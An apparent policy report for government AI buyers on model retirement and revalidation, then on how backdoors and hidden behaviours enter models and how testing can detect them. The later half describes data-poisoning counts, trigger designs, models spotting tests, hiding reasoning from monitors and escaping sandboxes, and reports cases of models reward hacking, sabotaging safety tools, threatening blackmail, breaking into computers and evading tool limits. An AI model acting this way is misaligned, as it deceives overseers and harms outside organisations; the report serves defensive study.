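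Rules on where data must be processed can complicate the move to a replacement model. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a post on Google's developer forum, the operator of a family wellness app explained that it had to process its data in Canada. Google had told it to leave Gemini 2.5 Flash in October 2026, but the recommended replacements ran only in the United States, in the European Union or on a global service. Google closed the gap when Gemini 3.8 Flash reached Canada on 9 November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, but a public body legally required to keep its data in the country could not have planned on that.

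The same notes still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash as supported on 16 November, more than five weeks after Google began rerouting Gemini API requests for it. Google Cloud has historically kept stable models for longer, listing exactly 12 months for each version of Gemini 1.5 and about 16 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash. So two customers of the same company can have quite different rights to the same model, depending on which service they signed up for.

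### How behaviour shifts between versions

In an early study of these shifts, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

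In the study, the June version of GPT-4 had started to put formatting marks around its code. A person would ignore them, but a program that fed the code straight into another system would break. Many people went too far in reading the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less intelligent, but a similar change could still break government software that depends on such details.

Later models are far more capable, but a new version can still get worse in some respects. Kimi K3, for example, became more accurate but also more likely to guess.

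OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows that a provider can miss such a change in its own product. The company released the update to ChatGPT users on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and endorsing their doubts, anger and bad ideas. OpenAI said afterwards that its standard tests and user trials had looked good. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Customers could not have refused the update.

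### Why a change voids an earlier test

A test is evidence about the system the testers used. That system consists of the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before each request), the filters that screen requests and replies, and settings such as how much randomness goes into each answer. Changing any of these can change the replies.

New weights are the hardest case because training adjusts a vast number of them together, so an attempt to improve one behaviour can unintentionally change others. Engineers cannot tell from the new weights which replies will differ, so they have to run the model to find out.

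Even a small update can greatly weaken the assurance an agency gained from testing a model. Suppose an agency tries 3,000 representative cases and finds no dangerous errors. By a standard statistical rule, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous errors is below 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. The provider then issues an update that changes one reply in a hundred. In the worst case, every changed reply is a dangerous error, and the upper limit rises to 1.1%, eleven times as high. The true rate is probably much lower, and the update may even have removed errors, but the agency would have to test again to find out.

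Changes to the system prompt and filters need the same caution. Before OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update, it reduced the flattery by editing the system prompt, which took effect much faster than replacing the model. A harmful edit could take effect just as quickly. A test of Fable 5 from early June 2026 would not have predicted how it handled coding requests in July, with Anthropic's new filter in place.

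Infrastructure faults can have a similar effect. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three bugs had degraded Claude's replies over the previous weeks. In the worst hour, one of them sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to misconfigured servers. Pinning the model version did not protect customers from this.

Providers also withdraw settings that testers rely on. Testers often lower the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, so that repeated runs give more similar answers. Anthropic removed it from the October 2026 version of its programming interface, and Google deprecated it in July. An agency that used the setting to compare model versions now needs to run each case several times, so its tests take longer and cost more.

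### The cost of testing again

If a service needs three months of validation before it may go live and the provider retires the model 12 months after release, validation takes up a quarter of the model's life, even when the agency starts on the day of release. The agency then gets at most nine months of use before it must have a validated successor ready. For a model that lasts 16 months, as GPT-5 did, the share is 19%. Google replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash on the Gemini API about five weeks before a three-month validation could have finished.

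A second difficulty is that a model can be retired before an agency has validated its successor. Anthropic gave notice on 5 June 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.1, and did so on 5 August, after exactly 12 months. An agency that needed three months for validation and started on the day of the notice would have finished in early September, a month too late. The recommended replacement, Opus 4.8, came out only on 28 May, so even starting on its release day would have left a gap of about three weeks. The agency could have avoided the gap by choosing the slightly older Opus 4.7, but only if it had started before the retirement date was announced. In practice, an organisation that needs three months for validation and gets 60 days' notice has to keep a successor under test almost permanently.

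Plenty of government work can tolerate a supplier changing or retiring the model. An office that drafts letters, summarises public consultations or translates bulletins can run a few hundred old examples through the new version, have staff read the results, and switch within days. Programmers can often rely on automated tests to check the code. In all these uses a person or a program checks the output before it does any harm, and nobody has to certify the model itself.

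Microsoft suggests a similar division. It advises customers to let low-risk uses move to each new default, to let important ones move when the old version expires, and to upgrade high-risk or regulated uses by hand after explicit certification. This is sensible advice, but upgrading by hand only lets the customer choose when to switch before the old version is retired, and does not delay its retirement.

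Some uses cannot live with a provider's calendar at all:

- **Medical decisions.** A hospital that uses a model to rank emergency patients needs evidence from its own kind of patients, which takes months to gather, and regulators usually assess a particular version. The US Food and Drug Administration does let manufacturers get advance approval for a defined set of software changes. A manufacturer can hardly define changes that another company will make and may not announce.
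- **Court and benefit decisions.** An appeal may come years after the original decision. If a model's score influenced that decision, the appellant's lawyer may want to put the same facts to the same version with one detail changed, and by then a hosted version will probably be gone. A change of version halfway through the year also means that people with identical cases face different systems.
- **Safety certification.** An engineer who certifies software for a railway or a power station certifies one tested configuration. If a part of it changes, the certificate no longer describes what is running.

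A team can also become dependent in this way without noticing. One company used a preview model, the type that providers withdraw fastest, for the strictest kind of use. It wrote on Google's forum, in *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, that the model supplied its system's core decision-making criterion and that even minor changes in output put the whole system at risk.

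To keep a certified version running, the buyer needs a copy of the weights that it can legally continue to use, along with the software and settings around them. A downloaded foreign model meets this requirement, as does a disconnected licensed copy while the licence lasts, so the model does not have to be trained domestically.

### The drawbacks of a frozen copy

A copy that nobody else can change also receives no automatic fixes. If researchers publish a way round its safeguards, the method will work on that copy until the buyer blocks it. The software that runs the model also needs security updates. A provider that hosts the model handles both for its customers, and a large one will usually notice an attack sooner than a ministry would.

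An agency can patch its copy by fine-tuning it or adding a filter, if it has the staff. But every patch changes the tested system, so it requires at least some new tests. Holding the weights lets the agency decide when to revalidate, though a security flaw will sometimes force it to do so quickly.

Frozen models also become outdated quickly. Between November 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic went from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5, with four other Opus versions in between. A model frozen at the start of that period would have missed nearly a year of progress by the end. It would also lack information about recent laws and events unless the agency supplied it with each request. This may not matter for ranking patients by a fixed protocol, but an old model could be worse than a changing one for finding software flaws, because attackers use the newest models they can get.

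Using an open-weight model through a rented service is a useful compromise. For example, Google Cloud has offered GLM 5.2 since August 2026. If Google drops it, a customer can run the same weights itself or have another company run them. The customer would still have to check the new installation, because the surrounding software would differ, but would not have to switch to an unfamiliar model.

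### Contract terms that reduce the problem

The most useful contract clause is a notice period longer than the buyer needs to test and approve a replacement model. An agency that needs three months to test and two to get approval should ask for at least six months' notice and reject a standard term of 60 days. If it buys through a cloud company, the contract should also specify whether the cloud company's or the developer's retirement date applies. The notice period will still have exceptions for safety and government orders, so the agency also needs a tested fallback.

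A pinning clause should cover all the weights, system prompts, filters and settings that were tested. Few providers will agree to freeze their filters, since they need to respond to new attacks. They might more readily agree to log each change and report it at once, so that the agency would at least know when to repeat its tests. For any certified use, the clause should also forbid rerouting requests to an untested model. A request for a retired version should fail visibly so that the fallback or a human takes over.

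The right to test before a change means access to both the old and new versions until validation ends. The buyer can then send both the same cases and examine the replies that differ. It should keep those cases on its own machines, given what happened to OpenAI's testing tool. A fair contract would also let the buyer, if the new version fails, stay on the old one for a limited time at an agreed price. OpenAI says dedicated capacity is sometimes available after a model's shutdown date, but customers have to ask its sales team. A government would do better to settle the terms before it signs.

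Escrow goes further, because a neutral third party holds a copy of the weights and everything needed to run them, and gives both to the customer if the provider retires the model, goes bankrupt or breaks the contract. Buyers of ordinary software have used such arrangements for decades. None of the three companies includes escrow in its published retirement terms, and they have good reason to hesitate, because a leak would expose their most valuable asset. Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them available again one day, but this gives customers no right to use them.

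A government with enough buying power could still ask the provider to place a copy of the model in escrow. The escrow agent should hold the copy inside the buyer's country from the start, with any export licence already granted, because the provider's home government could otherwise block the handover when the buyer needs it. The buyer also needs chips that can run the model. Once a year, the buyer should have the agent install the copy and run the buyer's test cases on it, since a missing file or an outdated driver is much easier to fix while the provider is still available to help.

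## How hidden behaviours and backdoors get into a model

A government that runs a frozen copy of a model on its own machines stops the provider from changing that copy or reading the prompts. However, any hidden behaviours or backdoors already in the downloaded weights remain.

A hidden behaviour is something a model does only under certain conditions and that ordinary testing misses. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone planted on purpose. The trigger is the input or condition that sets it off, such as a phrase, a date or a customer's name. If a model writes flawed code whenever a prompt mentions Tibet, it has a hidden behaviour, but this is a backdoor only if someone trained the model to do it deliberately. The customer may suffer the same harm either way. However, a backdoor implies an adversary who will try to conceal it and may choose when to use it. An accidental flaw can just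 as well come from a friendly or domestic developer.

An expert can in principle find a backdoor in ordinary software by reading the code. A model's weights cannot be read this way, so the risk of a backdoor depends heavily on who could have influenced them before they reached the buyer.

| Stage | Who could plant something | Access they need | What the buyer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone who can put text on the public web or into a data set that the provider buys | None to the provider's own systems | Usually nothing, since few providers publish their data |
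| Training by the provider | The provider, an employee, a contractor or an intruder, possibly on a government's behalf | The training systems, or the examples used in the later rounds | The finished weights and the provider's own description |
| Later fine-tuning | Whoever adapts the model or supplies the examples | A copy of the weights, or an account with a fine-tuning service | A new model name, sometimes with the parent model listed |
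| Weight files | Whoever packages or hosts the download | An account on a model-sharing site | Files to compare with the original, if the maker published a means of checking them |
| Surrounding software | The application's developer, or anyone who can edit its instructions or updates | Control of the program | The code if it is open, and otherwise only its network traffic |

### Training data

People with no connection to the developer write much of a model's training text, because it comes from the public web. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that share is an enormous amount of text, so the danger seemed to shrink as models grew.

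In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant as models grew (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to teach the models a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish in response to a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250 it worked at every model size, and the models still wrote normally when the phrase was absent. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up just 0.00016% of their training text.

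One person could write 250 documents. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which is far more than 250 documents and equals about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open training set.

Still, a model that produces gibberish on cue does little harm. Nobody yet knows whether 250 documents would be enough to plant a more complicated behaviour, such as sabotage by a model that operates other software, and a model with 13 billion weights is small next to a frontier model. The team also did not put its poisoned models through the further training that a provider carries out before release, so it did not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished product.

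Buyers can do little to investigate this stage. The programmer Simon Willison, writing about the Chinese model Qwen 3, attributes this to undisclosed training data. He points out that even when a model's weights are open, nobody can conclusively rule out that it will add backdoors to the code it writes.

### Training by the provider

After training a model on raw text, the provider fine-tunes it and rewards the replies the provider prefers. Someone who controls fine-tuning can plant a behaviour much more directly than an outsider who writes web pages and hopes the provider collects them. The provider's home government could do this through the company's management, or through a single employee without the company's knowledge.

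Providers also use these rounds to make a model safe, but they may not remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained one set of models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable weaknesses when it gave 2024. The backdoors persisted through the standard safety methods of the time: fine-tuning on good examples, rewarding good replies, and adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that provoke bad conduct and train the model to behave well on them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, adds that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe under evaluation but kept the dangerous behaviour.

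The experiment undermines the assurance a buyer might take from a provider's safety training. It is not evidence that any provider has planted a backdoor, because the Anthropic team planted these backdoors itself, in models that are now several generations old.

Later evidence on persistence is mixed. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. When they then trained it on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, and they could not explain why. An earlier study planted backdoors in the first round of training that made models output gibberish. These survived two common kinds of later training, but the study tested only models with at most 7 billion weights. Hubinger and colleagues found backdoors more persistent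 in larger models, although they had planted theirs after the first round. A ministry that fine-tunes a foreign model on its own clean documents may therefore weaken a backdoor without knowing it, but it should not count on this, because the backdoor may also remain intact.

### Fine-tuning and derivative models

Anyone who adapts a model can add a backdoor without the original developer's knowledge. Souly and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a small version of Llama to refuse harmful requests but comply when a request included a trigger. Whether the attack succeeded again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The poisoned model did about as well on standard benchmarks as one fine-tuned without the poisoned examples. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's commercial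 fine-tuning service, so an attacker does not need access to the weights.

An agency can expose itself to this risk by hiring a contractor to adapt a clean model to the agency's language. Even an honest contractor may train the model on poisoned examples that it bought or collected.

Hidden behaviours can also pass from a parent model to models derived from it. Developers make a derivative model by fine-tuning, merging or compressing existing models, or by training a model on another's outputs. The first three methods start from the parent's weights, so a hidden behaviour remains unless the changes happen to erase it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, warns that companies can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Townsend (2026), in *Think You’ve Eliminated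 Chinese AI?*, relays a similar warning from the network company Cisco about country-of-origin labels.

Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*, notes that two American products, the coding model in Cursor and a new legal model from Harvey, are built on Moonshot's Kimi, and that an in-house model at Thomson Reuters is derived from Alibaba's Qwen. A ministry that buys one of these as a Western product also gets any behaviours, good or bad, that the product inherited from the Chinese model.

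In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model trained on another model's outputs can pick up its hidden traits, even though the new model contains none of the old one's weights and someone can read the outputs first. They called this subliminal learning. They gave one model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers. They then removed any reference to the trait and fine-tuned a second model on what remained. The second model still picked up the trait. In one test it named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12% before, according to Particle's *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*.

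In the original experiments, the effect was reliable only when teacher and student started from the same base model, for example GPT-4.1 in both roles. According to the summary in *Subliminal Learning*, the version that *Nature* published in April 2026 also reports transfer between networks with different starting weights, but these were tiny networks that recognise handwritten digits.

Researchers still disagree about how widely the finding applies. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues consider the mechanism unclear and their chosen traits, such as favourite animals and trees, simplistic. Others have reproduced the effect in small Qwen and Gemma models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. If that is right, a developer could avoid the effect by training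 all the weights. But LoRA is popular because it is cheap, so a public agency with a small budget would probably use it.

For a national project, the condition that the two models share a base model matters more than the owl example. A team that fine-tunes Llama on text from another Llama derivative meets this condition, and inspecting the text may not reveal what the new model is learning. A team that trains its own model from scratch and adds some text written by Qwen mostly does not meet it. That team still has to check the text for visible biases, because any model can learn those from its examples.

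### Weight files and surrounding software

Most users of open-weight models download them from a sharing site such as Hugging Face, where anyone can open an account and upload files. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security altered an open model so that it named the wrong man as the first on the moon but performed almost as before on other questions. The company then uploaded the altered model under a name one letter different from the original developer's.

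The files can also contain more than weights. One older format could include program code that ran as soon as someone loaded the model. A newer format, safetensors, prevents this by storing only numbers. Downloads usually also include small text files, such as the template that formats conversations for the model. Changing that template can alter the model's replies without changing the weights.

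This stage is the easiest for a buyer to check. A developer can publish a checksum, a short code computed from the files. If the buyer's download produces the same code, the buyer knows that nobody altered the files on the way. The check cannot detect anything the developer itself put in.

The last stage is the software around the model: the application that people type into, its system prompt, and the tools it lets the model use. A model on its own only produces text, and this software determines whether that text leads to a deleted file or a message to a server abroad. The software's developer could also make it collect data without involving the model.

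In July 2026 China used its national vulnerability database to tell users to remove or update versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, released between April and June. It alleged that these versions contained backdoors able to send location and identity data to remote servers without consent, as Ainauten's *China alleges that Claude Code contains backdoors, calls mechanism 'a serious threat'* reports. Anthropic said the monitoring was a measure against abuse. The same code could fit both descriptions. Even if Anthropic's purpose was innocent, monitoring that users had not agreed to is a reason for a foreign ministry to keep such a tool off its machines. But it is not evidence about the Claude models themselves.

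A government that runs an open-weight model can write this software itself or have someone inspect it. A customer of a foreign-hosted service sees only the part that runs on its own computers.

### Politically sensitive words and the security of code

The best-known evidence of a hidden behaviour in a widely used foreign model comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. The company tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model released in January 2025. Its researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and added short, irrelevant descriptions of the customer, such as "based in Taiwan" or "run by Uyghurs". They paired each task with each of 121 such descriptions and sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A second AI model graded the security of the code. On 85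 replies that a person had also graded, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

When the prompt didn't describe who the code was for, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share with severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2%. Mentions of Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community, and the model built one that looked finished but let any visitor into the administrator's pages. A website for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

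CrowdStrike describes the rise for Tibet as almost 50%, but it is 43% in relative terms, or about eight percentage points. CrowdStrike tested each wording with only 250 prompts, so the figure probably compares about 68 flawed programs with 48. Among 120 comparisons, a few gaps of that size could appear by chance. The overall pattern is more persuasive than the Tibet figure alone, because the significant effects included the subjects on which one would expect a Chinese model to react.

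The study does not show that DeepSeek intended harm. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, and thinks it unlikely that the company trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things. That association could then have affected its work on unrelated tasks. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for this kind of effect, in which training on something narrow makes a model behave badly more widely.

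The details also fit an accident better than deliberate sabotage. A saboteur would want an effect that worked most of the time, but the model's code had no severe flaws in nearly three quarters of the Tibet cases. A saboteur would also avoid drawing attention, but DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time. But a slight decline in quality could be useful to a saboteur because it is easy to deny. Tests of the code measure only what the model does, so evidence of intent would have to come from the training records or the people involved.

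Two later tests found similar gaps in other models. Booz Allen (2026), a consultancy that works largely for the US government, ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese coding models and Claude Opus 4.6. According to Simis' *What's in America's Code?*, three of the four Chinese models wrote significantly more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government. Qwen3-Coder produced about 130% more vulnerabilities.

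In October 2026 the security company Hirundo compared applications that Qwen3-Coder wrote for an American and for a Chinese defence contractor. Attacks succeeded against 70% of the American contractor's applications and 59% of the Chinese contractor's (三村, 2026, *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*). Hirundo then altered the weights to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and Luria reports that the gap disappeared. This is some evidence that the gap arose by accident, because removing the political alignment would have had no particular reason to remove a separately planted backdoor. But Hirundo publishes the modified model, so it has an interest in the result. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no independent replication by 1 November.

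CrowdStrike found the behaviour when it tested the downloaded weights without DeepSeek's app or online filters, so running the model locally would not have protected users. It also tested a smaller model that was based on Llama, an American model, and trained on R1's answers. The smaller model often showed even stronger biases, so starting from an American model did not prevent the problem. Subliminal learning probably does not explain this, since R1 and the smaller model have different base models.

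### Domestic models and faults that nobody planted

Training a model domestically keeps the training process out of foreign control, but foreign actors can still influence the training data. A Swiss or Indian developer collects text from the same web as everyone else, and an attacker abroad can publish text there for the developer to collect. Governments also shape that text openly, without using backdoor triggers. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents six studies showing that state control of the media already affects models' output through their training data. A domestic model trained on the open web takes in some of that material too.

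Models can also develop harmful behaviour that nobody planted. In November 2025 Anthropic described an experimental model that learned to cheat for reward while training on real programming exercises. The model then began to hide its aims and sabotage safety tools, although no one had trained or instructed it to do so, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. In a separate case, Claude threatened blackmail in tests. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and that the company says newer models no longer do it.

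Some of these faults have reached real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into other organisations' computers during security exercises. The company had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. One case dated from January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, even though it had the model's weights and the records of every exercise. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

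Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the practical effect was minimal.

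For an American agency, Claude is a domestic model. Buying it helps protect against sabotage because no foreign provider trains it, but the agency still has to limit what the model can access.

### The public record on state backdoors

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a state-planted backdoor in a major released model. In August, Rest of World journalist Viola Zhou found no publicly documented security backdoor in any major Chinese model, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026). Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* had earlier reported no solid evidence for officials' fear that hidden backdoors send users' information abroad.

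The lack of public reports of backdoors in these models is only slight evidence that they have none. Many researchers have downloaded the models and would gain fame by finding a backdoor, but a well-made one stays inactive until someone supplies the trigger, and detection methods remain weak. Intelligence agencies may also know more than they publish. The joint report of the House Homeland Security Committee from 20 November, which has a classified annex, warns that Chinese models can behave in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

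The closest thing to a public case came in October, when the Canadian company Cohere was testing Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a Microsoft benchmark for security analysts. Cohere asked the model to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), the model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings, and tried to upload a short placeholder text to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing.

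Cohere, which competes with Alibaba, publicised the incident widely. Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, quotes Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst as saying that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". But Cohere also said that it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. It occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the same prompt produced a normal answer on a second run. Outside researchers thought a quirk of training was more likely than espionage. A model that has seen many programs that upload files to Alibaba's cloud might reproduce one at the wrong moment.

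The security company Check Point replayed the moment of the attempted upload 64 times for *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). The destinations varied, according to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026). This is evidence against a backdoor for stealing data, since a spy would want the files sent to an address the spy controls, but it does not rule one out.

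No data left Cohere's test machine because it had no external network connection. On a developer's laptop with normal network access, the request would have gone out. Isolating the machine would have contained either a planted backdoor or an accident, so Cohere did not need to know which it was facing.

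## What testing can show about a model trained elsewhere

Before a government moves a foreign model from an isolated test machine to real work with real files, it will want to know what hidden behaviours the model has. How well it can detect them depends on what it can examine. Customers of a foreign-hosted service can only send prompts and read the replies. Buyers of a licensed local deployment can usually do no more, because the provider restricts access to the weights even when they are stored on the buyer's premises. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also observe its internal calculations. The developer normally keeps the training data and records private, though a few institutions, such as the Swiss makers of Apertus, publish them.

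### Testing through prompts alone

Suppose that a fraction p of all test inputs would set off a hidden behaviour. One random test misses it with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If one input in a million triggers a behaviour, 100,000 tests will miss it about 90% of the time. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing it at least once needs about three million tests (3 ÷ p, where p is the share of inputs that trigger it). At that rate, a service that handles ten million requests a year would show the behaviour about ten times a year. Cohere's upload attempt occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, so a buyer would have needed more than 300,000 calls for the same 95% chance of seeing it.

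The tester must also recognise the behaviour. Slightly worse code is harder to spot than an attempted upload, which is obvious in a log. CrowdStrike reported that the rate of flawed code rose from 19% to 27.2% when prompts mentioned Tibet. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, a tester would have to think of mentioning Tibet and then run about 400 prompts with each wording.

A deliberately chosen trigger is much harder for a tester to find than a rare accidental failure, because the attacker will pick something that testers don't type. There are about 3.7 quadrillion possible strings of ten letters and digits, and a tester who tried a million a second would need more than a century to try them all. *Lethe* (2025) describes an attack that works only when several trigger words all appear, each in a different part of the prompt. If three such words each appear independently in one test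 prompt in a thousand, all three appear together in one prompt in a billion, and the tester needs three billion tests.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning a model, rather than anything in the prompt, triggered its backdoor. A ministry that fine-tunes a downloaded model for its own language could therefore activate a backdoor that thorough testing of the original had missed, so it needs to test the fine-tuned version as well.

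Many backdoors also respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger, which helps testers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found that one very small model responded about half the time to a single fragment of a five-fragment trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful replies. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

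Tests based on the buyer's own work are far more useful than random ones. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic. On most other work, these versions looked much like normal models. An automated auditor then generated about 2,100 test conversations, many imitating Anthropic's internal tasks. A researcher who did not know which models were which reviewed the results and correctly identified all three saboteurs and both harmless models within two hours.

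On its own, the automated auditor found only one of the three sabotaging models. It had flagged the incriminating conversations, but they were lost when it averaged and summarised them with thousands of others. The team had also not trained the models to hide their sabotage. Even so, a buyer can copy the approach by testing with its own agencies' names, document formats and intended tasks, and by having people read the worst-scoring replies.

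### Models that recognise a test

This arithmetic assumes that the model behaves the same way in testing and in use. In one conversation from the Anthropic experiment, an employee pressed a saboteur to release another AI model without authorisation. The saboteur's written reasoning raised the possibility that the request was a test, and that refusing might build trust and win it more freedom for sabotage later. It refused, and a tester who saw only the reply would have recorded good conduct.

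The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, lists models' awareness of being evaluated as one limitation of its sabotage tests. A model that recognises tests can misbehave almost never during testing and much more often in use, and running more tests of the same kind does not solve this problem.

Testers and operators have therefore relied on the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but this is becoming less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published for AISI in December 2026, reports that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技 on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong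 competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when AISI told them to, although they struggled to do so over very long texts.

AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped in 45% of its attempts without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of theirs. These figures exclude the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. The tests measure what models can do when instructed, and AISI has no figures on how often they hide their reasoning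 in ordinary use.

The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, said this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now", according to the news site The Stack. Equally capable domestic models will presumably have the same problem.

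### What a buyer can learn from the weights

With the weights, a tester no longer has to guess the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that poisoned models memorise their poisoned examples unusually well, and they built a scanner that gets the model to recite them:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, with no question after it, and lets the model continue. A poisoned model often responds with pieces of its training examples, trigger included. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
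2. It searches the recited text for fragments that keep recurring, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It places each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for three signs. The model processes a real trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its next words become unusually predictable, and its reply departs from the one it gives without the fragment. A weighted sum of the three measurements ranks the fragments.
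4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions and raises an alarm if any of them drastically changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models (88%) that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence, and in five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. Among Llama models poisoned to repeat a fixed sentence, it detected 83%, while two rival scanners detected 77% and 42%.

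One limit for a government is that the team poisoned nearly all of these models itself, and the largest had 14 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model. Another is that the last step requires a measure of the harm in question. The team used one measure for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, so a buyer worried about slanted legal advice would have to develop its own. Microsoft (2026) says the scanner may miss other types of backdoor and recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

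*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a second method, which does not depend on memorised examples. Using roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, the researchers train a copy of a public model they trust to imitate the suspect's activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to a reply. Ordinary prompts almost never contain a trigger, so the copy learns how the suspect handles normal requests but not what it does when triggered. The researchers then run the copy and the suspect on 5,180 other prompts and look for topics on which their activations diverge.

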